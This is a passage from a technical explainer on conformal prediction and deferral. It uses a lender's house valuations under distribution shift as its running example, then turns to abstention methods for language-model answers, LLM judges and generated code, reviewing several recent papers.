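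Lawal and colleagues show this with simulated buildings whose heating load rises with the amount of glazing. They trained models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%, where the average load was 25.4 kWh per square metre. A quantile forest and conformalized quantile regression with boosted trees both predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. The 95% intervals of the five tree-based methods that never defer covered only 2% to 4% of the test buildings. Calibration couldn't fix these intervals because the correction was calculated from buildings where the intervals were already roughly in the right place.

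The usual neural networks extrapolate in a straight line instead. Five networks trained on the same sales can follow nearly the same line, and they then predict similar prices for a very large house whether or not the line is right. If prices level off above 250 square metres, all five overvalue the house, but their predictions still differ little. On the heating data the trend did continue, and an ensemble predicted 24.5.

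A Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, predicted 21.9. Its estimate moved in the wrong direction, back towards the overall average, but its interval widened.

### Twelve methods under three grades of shift

The heating data are one of seven engineering datasets in Lawal and colleagues' preprint. They tested 95% intervals from 12 methods under three conditions:

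- In distribution, they divided the data at random.
- Under soft shift, the test cases leaned towards one end of a variable such as air temperature, but still overlapped the training data.
- Under hard shift, five datasets required extrapolation, for example to concrete older than 28 days or to the hottest quarter of a power plant's hours. In the other two the relation itself changed. Jet engines developed a fault that was absent from the training data, and a street air-quality sensor went from autumn into winter.

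They tuned every method using only the original data, as a developer would have to before deployment, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets. The last column shows the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width |
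|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
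| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Conformal, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases | 36% |

In distribution, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always answer each covered between 40% and 75% of cases on average. The two Gaussian-process methods had the highest coverage, mainly because their intervals were very wide. On the naval data, one version covered every case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of outcomes, too wide to be useful for making decisions.

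Average coverage was lower under extrapolation (46%) than when the relation between inputs and target changed (81%). But the changed relation was harder to anticipate. Coverage for the air-quality sensor dropped in December, the first month of the test period, and stayed low until March, so checks on the preceding months would have found nothing wrong.

Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and absolute error across datasets was 0.65 for the ensemble, about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for fixed-width intervals. The ensemble's intervals were much too narrow, but they were often wider where the errors were larger. A lender that always defers the 20% of valuations with the widest intervals might therefore still catch many of the large errors, but one that accepts every valuation with an interval below a fixed width would accept too many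 bad ones. These correlations cover only shifted cases, so they don't show that shifted cases would have wider intervals than unshifted ones in a mixed stream of applications.

Tuning did not help under hard shift, where it was most needed. A method's gain on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with its gain in distribution and 0.40 with its gain under soft shift, but only 0.04 with its gain under hard shift. For the conformal Gaussian process, tuning cut coverage on the naval data from 100% to 54% and raised it on the heating data from 25% to 72%.

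Even without any shift, it is easy to split the data incorrectly. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration rows from the engine data at random, so that the same engine could appear in both training and calibration data, fixed-width intervals covered 90% of cases on new engines. When they kept each engine's rows together, coverage was 96%. Similarly, a lender that will value flats in new developments should keep all sales from each development together when it splits the data.

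Seven datasets are too few to rank the methods, and three of them come from simulators. The finding that the methods generally fail under extrapolation is easier to trust, because past data contain no information about errors in regions the data don't cover.

### Weighted conformal prediction

When only the mix of inputs changes, the lender can give more weight to the past sales that resemble its new applications. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration sale by

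w(x) = (frequency of x among new inputs) ÷ (frequency of x among calibration inputs).

If villas go from 10% to 40%, each villa gets a weight of 4 and each terraced house a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. The correction c is then a weighted quantile of the scores. The new house also takes a share of the total weight, and since nobody knows its score, the method counts that score as infinite. Its share is

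w(x) ÷ (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

This is why an unfamiliar house gets an infinite interval. Suppose the weights of 99 calibration sales add up to 99. A new house with a weight of 1 makes up 1% of the total, which has little effect. If its weight is above 11, it makes up more than 10%, leaving the calibration sales with less than 90%. No finite correction can then reach 90% coverage, so the interval includes every possible price and the lender should defer the house.

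Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. After they skewed the test inputs, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of cases, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. They used the exact weights, but a lender would have to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell new applications from calibration sales. This doesn't require prices for the new applications.

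Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

With 90 sales of weight 1 and ten of weight 10, the lender has roughly the precision of 33 equally weighted sales.

Lawal and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier and applied them to conformalized quantile regression. The table shows the share of cases the method deferred by returning an infinite interval.

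| Dataset | Effective sample size, soft shift | Deferred, soft shift | Deferred, hard shift | Coverage of answered cases, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | 12 | 54% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 100% | none answered |
| Naval propulsion | 130 | 0% | 100% | none answered |
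| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, it deferred 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Deferring most cases is right under such shift, but the few it still answers can be wrong. On the concrete data, it answered about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of them.

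Under soft shift, the deferrals came from small effective samples. Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights on six datasets, and the method deferred more cases with those weights, 28% compared with 26%. A lender that wants fewer of these deferrals needs more calibration sales, and a better classifier probably won't help much.

The weights depend only on the houses' records. If all prices fall by 20% and the mix of houses stays the same, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary calibration. The high coverage observed on the engine and air-quality data was therefore not guaranteed.

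For gradual changes in price, the lender can fix the weights in advance and favour recent sales. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound on how much coverage this can lose:

loss of coverage ≤ w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ.

Here the weights add up to at most 1, and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when sale i and the new house trade places. Suppose dᵢ is 0.02 for last quarter's sales and 0.20 for older ones. If last quarter's sales hold 25% of the weight, coverage can fall by up to 15.5 percentage points. If they hold 80%, it can fall by at most 5.6. Nobody knows dᵢ in practice, so the bound is more useful as a reason to give recent data more weight than as a number to report. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) adds that fixed weights keep the usual guarantee if the data have not changed, while weights based on an estimated ratio do not.

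### Adaptive conformal inference

If true prices keep arriving, the lender can adjust its intervals after every miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working rate αₜ, which determines the quantile of the scores used for the next interval. After each case,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. They used γ = 0.005. For a target of 90% coverage, starting from α₁ = 0.10:

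1. The first price falls outside its interval. The working rate becomes 0.10 + 0.005 · (0.10 − 1) = 0.0955, so the next interval uses the 90.45% quantile and is slightly wider.
2. The second price falls inside. The rate becomes 0.0955 + 0.005 · 0.10 = 0.0960, and the next interval is slightly narrower.

Nine hits raise the rate by as much as one miss lowers it, so the rate drifts unless one interval in ten misses. After 23 misses in a row, the rate would be negative and the method would return an infinite interval. That interval could not miss, so the rate would then rise again.

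Because the working rate stays within narrow limits, the long-run miss rate has to approach the target whatever happens to the data. After T cases, the two differ by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γT),

which is 181/T here. That is a loose guarantee for a small lender, at 18 percentage points after 1,000 sales and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the widths jump around more.

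Gibbs and Candès ran an experiment on the volatility of 12 stocks and highlighted four for which fixed calibration clearly failed. For one of these, Fannie Mae, fixed calibration failed to cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance.

The guarantee applies to average coverage over a sequence of cases, not to any one house. A method that returned infinite intervals for nine houses and an empty interval for the tenth would also have 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a close relative of the method, run with a constant step size, keeps alternating between almost certain coverage and almost certain failure, even when the data never change. With steps that shrink over time, the method can settle at the right coverage rate, but it reacts more slowly to a later change.

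Like ordinary calibration, the method corrects all intervals by the same rule at any moment, so misses among villas also widen the intervals for terraced houses. With a fixed width threshold, the lender would defer more houses of both types.

### When the lender stops seeing its errors

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true value after every prediction, but a system that defers some cases often can't get it for the predictions it accepts. When an owner refinances, for example, there is no sale price to compare with the model's estimate, so the lender gets an independent figure only for the houses it sends to an appraiser.

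Suppose a lender receives 1,000 such applications a month, accepts 700 valuations and defers 300. A change in the market raises the share of bad valuations among those accepted from 2% to 10%, or from 14 a month to 70. The lender doesn't detect them because it appraises only the deferred homes. Those appraisals may give some warning, but not if the change affects only ordinary flats, which the lender rarely defers. If it retrains its error model on the appraised homes, the training data will contain few recent examples of ordinary flats.

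The simplest remedy is to appraise a random sample of the accepted houses. Auditing 10% of them adds 70 appraisals a month. If 10% of accepted valuations are bad, the chance that the sample contains none is 0.9⁷⁰, or less than 0.1%. At $500 each, the appraisals cost $35,000 a month, so a small lender may have to audit fewer houses and wait longer for a clear answer.

The lender must weight each of these results by the number of applications it represents. Suppose 45 of the 300 deferred valuations and seven of the 70 audited ones are bad. Each audited house represents ten accepted houses, so the estimate is 45 + 70 = 115 bad valuations among 1,000 applications, or 11.5%. Pooling the 370 appraisals without weights would give 14%. The lender can audit large loans more often, as long as it records each house's chance of selection and weights the result by the inverse of that chance.

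The adaptive update can also use audited cases, but it adjusts slowly. After a year of 70 audits a month, or 840 in total, the bound for γ = 0.005 is still 22 percentage points. With γ = 0.05 the bound is 2.3 points, but three misses in a row are enough to make the interval infinite. Periodic recalibration on audited houses is probably more practical for most lenders.

Other systems have the opposite problem of getting feedback only on the outputs they release. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that either answers a question or responds "I don't know." Users rate the answers, for example with a thumbs up or down, but never supply the correct one. If the model abstains, nobody learns whether its answer would have been correct.

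Their algorithm keeps a list of possible confidence thresholds and draws one at random for each question, favouring those that have done well. A correct answer has a loss of 0. For a target error rate α and a weight λ, a wrong answer has a loss of λ/(1 + λ) and an abstention has a loss of (1 + λα)/(1 + λ). With α = 10% and λ = 100, these losses are 0.99 and 0.11, so answering has the lower expected loss when the chance of an error is below α + 1/λ, or 11%.

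The algorithm can use one rating to evaluate many thresholds. If the model's confidence is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, every threshold up to 0.7 would have released the same answer, so the rating applies to all of them. If the threshold is 0.8, the model abstains and the algorithm gets no information about the answer. Sharing ratings across thresholds improves the bound on the algorithm's excess loss by a factor of about √H for H thresholds, or about ten for 100 thresholds, compared with a standard method that updates only the threshold it used.

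Lee and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share grows no faster than about √T over T questions, even if an adversary chooses the questions. The excess error rate among answered questions therefore shrinks as long as the model keeps answering a reasonable share. They report that the method controlled the error rate in question-answering tests with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 while still answering a competitive share of questions. The guarantee applies to errors as rated by users, so it depends on how well users recognise wrong answers.

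This algorithm doesn't directly fit the refinancing lender, because the lender learns most from the houses it defers. But the lender, like the algorithm, must make some decisions at random to keep collecting evidence from both sides of the threshold.

### A monitoring routine

A lender can run the following four checks every month. It needs all of them because a fall in prices can leave the deferral rate unchanged.

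| What to track | Change | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | Rises or falls sharply | A different mix of houses, or a fault in the data feed | Find the features that changed, check the effective sample size, then reweight or collect new sales |
| Error on audited houses | Rises while the deferral rate stays flat | A changed relation between records and prices | Defer more houses at once, recalibrate on recent prices, then retrain |
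| Interval coverage by subgroup | Falls in one district or property type | A local change that the average conceals | Defer that group until it has its own calibration |
| Reviewer load | Exceeds what appraisers can handle | More deferrals, or harder ones | Add appraisers or lend less against the uncertain value |

The deferral rate is the quickest signal that the data have changed, because it can be calculated without prices. If a lender normally defers 20% of 1,000 monthly applications, chance moves the rate by about 1.3 percentage points from month to month, so a jump to 25% is worth investigating.

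Audited errors arrive more slowly, and a lender that checks them every week will eventually see a bad run by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that allows constant checking. In a simple version, the lender starts with a balance of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when a new audited error is in the larger half of all errors so far, and by 0.5 when it is in the smaller half. An alarm goes off if the balance reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. Eight errors in a row from the larger half, counted from the start, would trigger the alarm. The balance shrinks during long quiet periods, which makes the test slow to detect a later change. The lender could restart it each quarter and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

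Coverage within subgroups takes the longest to estimate. Seventy audits a month spread evenly over ten districts give seven per district, so the standard error of a 90% coverage rate is 11 percentage points after one month and still almost five after six. The lender can audit more heavily in districts where a failure would be expensive, or combine districts with similar houses.

Reviewer load matters because a shift in the data tends to cause the most deferrals when the model is least reliable. If deferrals rise from 200 to 300 a month and the appraisers can handle 200, the backlog grows by 100 houses a month. Raising the width limit until only 200 houses are deferred would avoid the backlog, but it would do so by accepting valuations that the original limit would have deferred. It's safer to give the appraisers the houses where they can prevent the largest losses, and to offer the other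 deferred applicants a smaller loan or a later decision.

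## Scoring a whole generated answer for deferral

A lender might also use a language model to answer questions about a property, such as when the lease on a flat ends or whether the owner may sublet it. Some of the answers will be wrong, and the lender wants to send those questions to a lawyer. But the lender can't subtract a written answer from the true one, so the answer has no residual or prediction interval.

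### Choosing an error function

Many different answers can be correct: "In 2085" and "in about sixty years" may both be right about the lease. There is also no natural way to measure how far a text is from the truth, and simple substitutes can fail badly. One common substitute, the F1 score, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in a reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "The owner may sublet the flat", the answer "The owner may not sublet the flat" has an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1, although it means the opposite. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use word overlap for short factual answers. They consider it a poor choice for long ones, so they ask a language model whether the two texts match.

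Different kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. An answer about a lease, for example, could give the wrong date, leave out an important clause or invent a restriction. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, handle a simple case of this when they check scientific claims. They assume that affirming an unsupported claim is worse than rejecting a supported one. Their system chooses from a few fixed labels, so the usual methods for classifiers apply.

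A generated number is an exception. If a language model values a house at £240,000, the lender can treat this figure as f(x), train an error model on past residuals and calibrate an interval as before.

For other outputs, the lender needs an extra step at the start:

1. Choose an error function ℓ(x, ŷ), which measures how bad the answer ŷ is for the question x. It could be 1 if a lawyer would reject the answer and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests that a program fails.
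2. Calculate the error for a set of past answers.
3. Find a score that predicts this error for a new answer, when no reference is available.
4. Defer the question if the predicted error is above a threshold.

After this, the lender can rank answers, set thresholds and draw risk curves as it does for valuations. But it no longer has an interval width in pounds, and its results depend on how well the error function reflects what it cares about.

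### Spread of meaning across samples

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the lender can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to turn this into a score, called semantic entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. Two answers normally go in the same group if each one implies the other, according to a separate language-inference model.
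3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

*HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Suppose seven of ten answers give 2085 as the end of the lease, two give 2095, and one describes the flat as freehold. The entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

where "nats" means that the logarithms are natural. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if they all agreed.

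Grouping removes differences in wording that would otherwise look like uncertainty, but mistakes in grouping bring them back. If the inference model splits the seven matching answers into groups of four and three because some include the day and month, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28. Questions with several correct answers cause a similar problem. For example, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that "London" and "Paris" are equally good answers to a request for a European capital. They therefore let the comparison depend on the question.

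A more serious problem is that semantic entropy measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If all ten answers give 2095 and the lease ends in 2085, the entropy is 0 and the lender accepts the answer. More samples don't help if the model nearly always gives the same wrong date. With ten samples, chance can also hide disagreement. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time still gives ten matching answers in 35% of cases.

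These cases also limit how safe the lender can make the system. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy, and 60 of those 400 answers are wrong. Even the strictest entropy threshold accepts all 400, so 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. The lender can accept fewer by breaking the ties at random, but on average 15% of those will still be wrong.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. They tested four small language models on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and open-ended medical exam questions. With Qwen3 4B, many TriviaQA answers, both correct and wrong, had an entropy of zero. With Ministral 8B, deferral by entropy could bring the error rate on the biomedical questions down to 15% only if the system answered almost nothing.

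### Learned predictors of correctness

The closest counterpart to an error model is a classifier that predicts whether the language model's answer is correct. It can detect a consistent mistake if its training data included similar mistakes.

As a language model reads a question, it computes a long list of numbers that represents the text. Phillips and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these numbers, using past questions labelled 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Researchers call a simple model like this a probe. This probe uses only the numbers computed from the question, so it can estimate the chance of a correct answer before the language model writes anything.

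The table shows the AUROC of each score for detecting wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, and the rank correlation between the two scores.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Neither score is always better, and they are only moderately correlated, so combining them should work better than using either one. Phillips and colleagues combined them with a second logistic regression. Averaged over the four models, the combination improved detection on all three datasets and usually improved the risk curve. But on the medical exam questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably bring the actual error rate closer to the target. The combination was trained on the same examples as the probe,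 so it learned from probe outputs that were slightly more accurate than they would be on new examples. An error model fitted to training residuals has a similar problem. The four models are also small, and larger ones may fail differently.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* proposes training a probe to predict semantic entropy itself. This avoids repeated sampling, but a probe that predicts entropy well also gives a low score to mistakes the model makes consistently.

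Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use more detailed information from inside the model. In each layer, blocks called MLPs update the representation of each word, and earlier research suggests that these blocks store much of the model's factual knowledge. The researchers measure how much the blocks contribute to the representation, how far it turns from layer to layer, and whether it points in the direction typical of correctly answered questions. They train boosted trees to compute a confidence score from these measurements and the probability of each generated word.

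The table shows the AUROC for Gemma 3 4B. Perplexity is a standard score that is high when the model assigned low probabilities to its own words.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Geometry-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Simple Questions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
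| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, probably because the dataset's questions invite common misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. The geometry-based score had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 80% of each dataset's labelled questions, while the other two scores in the table used no labels. Even with the better score, only 75.0% of accepted answers were correct on average.

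A developer can also train the language model itself to respond "I don't know". TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. This resembles training a gate together with a valuation model, and in both cases the benefit could come from better deferral or from better answers.

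Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the effect of a better deferral score from the effect of training that corrects answers. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions wrongly and the lender defers 40. If 24 of the deferred answers were wrong, 16 wrong answers remain among the 60 accepted, an error rate of 27%. If a better score increases the number of wrong answers deferred from 24 to 34, six remain and the error rate falls to 10%. If training also corrects three of those six, the rate falls to 5%.

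TruthRL and deferral by semantic entropy were about equally good at choosing which answers to defer when compared at the same acceptance rates across three models and three sets of factual questions. With semantic entropy, 84.6% of the deferred answers would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model only for accuracy and used a separate probe to decide which answers to defer. This system's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The lead over TruthRL is small, and the error rate was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But the lender can change this system's acceptance rate by moving a threshold, while TruthRL's rate hardly changed even when the researchers retrained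 it with different rewards.

### Intervals for a judge's score

Some answers, such as a summary of a survey report, are more or less complete rather than right or wrong, so a lender might rate their quality from 1 to 5. A language model that rates another model's output this way is called a judge. Its rating is a number, so the lender can put an interval around it.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use an LLM judge's output to predict an interval for the human rating. They record the probability the judge assigns to each of the five possible ratings when it writes its own. They use the logarithms of these probabilities to predict quantiles of the human rating, then calibrate the interval on held-out examples that people have also rated.

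A final adjustment moves the ends of the interval to ratings on the scale. If people can give only whole numbers, an interval from 1.6 to 4.3 contains the same ratings as one from 2 to 4, so narrowing it doesn't reduce coverage. Replacing an interval of 2.2 to 3.9 with 2 to 4 adds the ratings 2 and 4, which can raise coverage but not lower it.

The table shows results of conformalized quantile regression for 1,600 summaries before this adjustment. The true value is the average of three people's ratings, and the judge is a version of Qwen 32B that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model.

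| Quality rated | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 1.16 | 93.9% |
| Fluency | 1.31 | 93.0% |
| Relevance | 2.13 | 91.1% |
| Coherence | 2.67 | 92.5% |

On the 1-to-5 scale, which spans 4 points, an interval for coherence typically rules out only a third of the range. On four reasoning datasets, the average widths were between 3.0 and 3.8 points. These intervals had high coverage but gave almost no information. Part of the reason may be that each of those datasets has only about 200 examples, half of them used for calibration.

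The lender should accept one of these answers when the lower bound of its interval is high enough, for example at least 4, rather than rank the answers by width. For a house price, a narrow interval suggests a small error. But a rating already measures how good the answer is, so a narrow interval from 1 to 2 means the answer is almost certainly bad. A width threshold would accept that answer before one with an interval from 3 to 5.

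Width cannot rank the answers at all in the absolute-residual version that *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes, because every interval is equally wide.

### Conformal abstention and selective generation

A score only ranks answers. To guarantee a limit on wrong answers, the lender has to calibrate a threshold on questions whose correct answers it knows. Different calibration methods give different guarantees.

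Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their version conformal abstention. For each question, they sample several answers and count how many of the others match each one. The system returns the answer with the most matches, if it has at least λ of them, and otherwise abstains. They then compare the returned answers to n calibration questions with the references and choose the smallest λ for which

(wrong answers returned + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

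With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong answers. If a new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that the system returns a wrong answer to it is then at most 10%.

This probability covers all questions and counts deferrals as harmless. If the system answers 100 of the 199 questions and gets 19 wrong, it meets the 10% limit even though 19% of its answers are wrong. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can do worse.

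A user who reads only the returned answers needs a limit on selective risk instead. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) controls the share of returned answers that are wrong, which it calls the false discovery rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, control this share for any uncertainty score. For each possible threshold, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the accepted answers, then choose the loosest threshold whose limit is below α.

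The paper's theorem requires fixing a list of K thresholds in advance and dividing the permitted failure probability δ by K. The paper's algorithm instead tries every observed score as a threshold and uses δ undivided. The theorem does not cover this algorithm, so a developer should follow the theorem.

Xu, Chen and colleagues fix the acceptance rate first and then use Bayes' rule to bound the share of accepted answers that are correct:

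share correct ≥ (share of correct answers accepted) × (overall accuracy) ÷ (acceptance rate).

Suppose the model answers 600 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and the lender accepts half of all answers and at least 70% of the correct ones. The lower bound on the share of accepted answers that are correct is then about 0.70 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 84%. But the proof treats the observed 60% as the model's true accuracy, which could easily be 57% or 63%. Those values would give bounds of about 80% and 88%, so the 84% is better read as an estimate than as a guarantee.

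No method can meet a strict limit without deferring a certain number of questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, cite a result by Kotte that gives the minimum. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of the accepted ones may be, the system must defer at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of the questions. With μ = 40% and α = 10%, this is a third. A perfect score would defer exactly that many, and a real score has to defer more.

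### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

A deferred case can go to another model for review. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with models that judge which of two answers is better. The system starts with a cheap judge and passes the case to a stronger one if the first judge's confidence is below a threshold. If the strongest judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains.

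One way to estimate a judge model's confidence is to show it a few past choices by one human annotator and ask for its own choice. This is repeated with examples from other annotators, and the probabilities are averaged. Confidence is low when the judge's choices differ depending on whose examples it saw. For GPT-4-turbo on summaries of Reddit posts, this method reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 20 to 4 percentage points.

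They set each threshold using 500 human-labelled comparisons, testing the strictest value first and then looser ones. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system agrees with the majority of human annotators on at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases it judges. Unlike the limit in conformal abstention, this guarantee covers only the accepted cases.

The table shows how often each method reached 90% agreement over 1,000 random splits of the data, with δ = 10%.

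| Method | Cases judged | Splits that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo when stated confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold with 90% observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method failed about half the time because a threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set is about as likely to miss the target on new cases as to exceed it. Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds this way too, so some of the gap between their target and actual error rates is probably due to chance in the calibration set.

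All three judges are now old models, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method does not depend on them. The two weaker judges, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, handled 56% of the cases that the system judged, which would have saved much of the cost of using GPT-4-turbo throughout. The lender should check how well the strongest judge does on the cases that reach it, because these are harder than average.

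### Running generated code

When a model writes code, the lender can compare what two programs do instead of how they are written. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model for 64 programs and 64 test inputs for each task. They run every program on the inputs and group those that give the same outputs. The score is either the share of programs in the largest group or the entropy of the groups.

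The generated tests can be faulty. If the task is to calculate the nth Fibonacci number, a test might use a negative n. Correct programs might then return 0, report an error or never finish, so they end up in different groups even though they agree on every valid input. Zhou and colleagues remove tests that make most programs crash or give widely varying outputs.

Their error function is the probability that three randomly chosen programs are all wrong. The system should abstain if this probability is above 20%, which happens when fewer than about 42% of the model's programs are correct. They use the benchmark's own tests to label the calibration tasks, but use only generated tests for new tasks.

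The experiments tested four code models on 164 Python problems from HumanEval and nearly 1,000 from MBPP. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on HumanEval, 73% of the best version's refusals were correct, compared with 24% for a baseline that used the generated tests without filtering. On MBPP, the method met the 20% limit by refusing about 30% of tasks, while a perplexity threshold had to refuse over 80%.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the hopeless tasks the system caught, because a system can catch all of them by refusing everything. Their other figures imply that the best version caught only about 43% of the hopeless tasks on HumanEval. Programs that share one misunderstanding of the task form a single large group, as ten identical wrong answers do. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably fail on fewer of these problems.

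The guarantee again counts refused tasks as harmless and limits an average over tasks. The paper also states the guarantee for each individual task, but this doesn't follow from the method.

### When the correctness label is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on labels that mark past answers as right or wrong. If the labels are too lenient, the lender will accept too many bad answers, and its own tests will not reveal the problem.

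*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* counts an answer as correct if the reference answer follows logically from it. If the reference is "The lease ends in 2085", the answer "The lease ends in 2085 and forbids subletting" counts as correct even if the lease allows subletting. Xu, Chen and colleagues object that such definitions can admit misleading answers, though they too use language models to decide which answers are correct.

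In some cases the lender can allow for label errors in the bound. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) estimates correctness from automatic tests and adds the permitted error of the estimate to the bound. If at most 8% of accepted programs are labelled wrong, and at most 2% are wrongly labelled correct, then at most 10% are actually wrong. This only works if the lender has a reliable limit on the 2% figure.

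Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of label matters for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. Developers usually run the generated query and a reference query on one database and count the answer as correct if the results match. This test can accept a wrong query. Suppose a lender asks for all flats sold for more than 5 million kroner, and the system searches for those sold for at least 5 million. The two queries return the same list if no flat sold for exactly 5 million. In one benchmark, Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results on the supplied databases. The queries in almost all of these pairs returned different results on a larger suite of test databases.

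They then tested a simple deferral system on 508 questions, using four models specialised in SQL. For each question, the system generated 50 queries, grouped them by result and used the share in the largest group as its confidence. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, the method behind conformal abstention, with a 10% limit on risk. When they judged the same answers with the test suite instead of the single database, the measured risk was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher.

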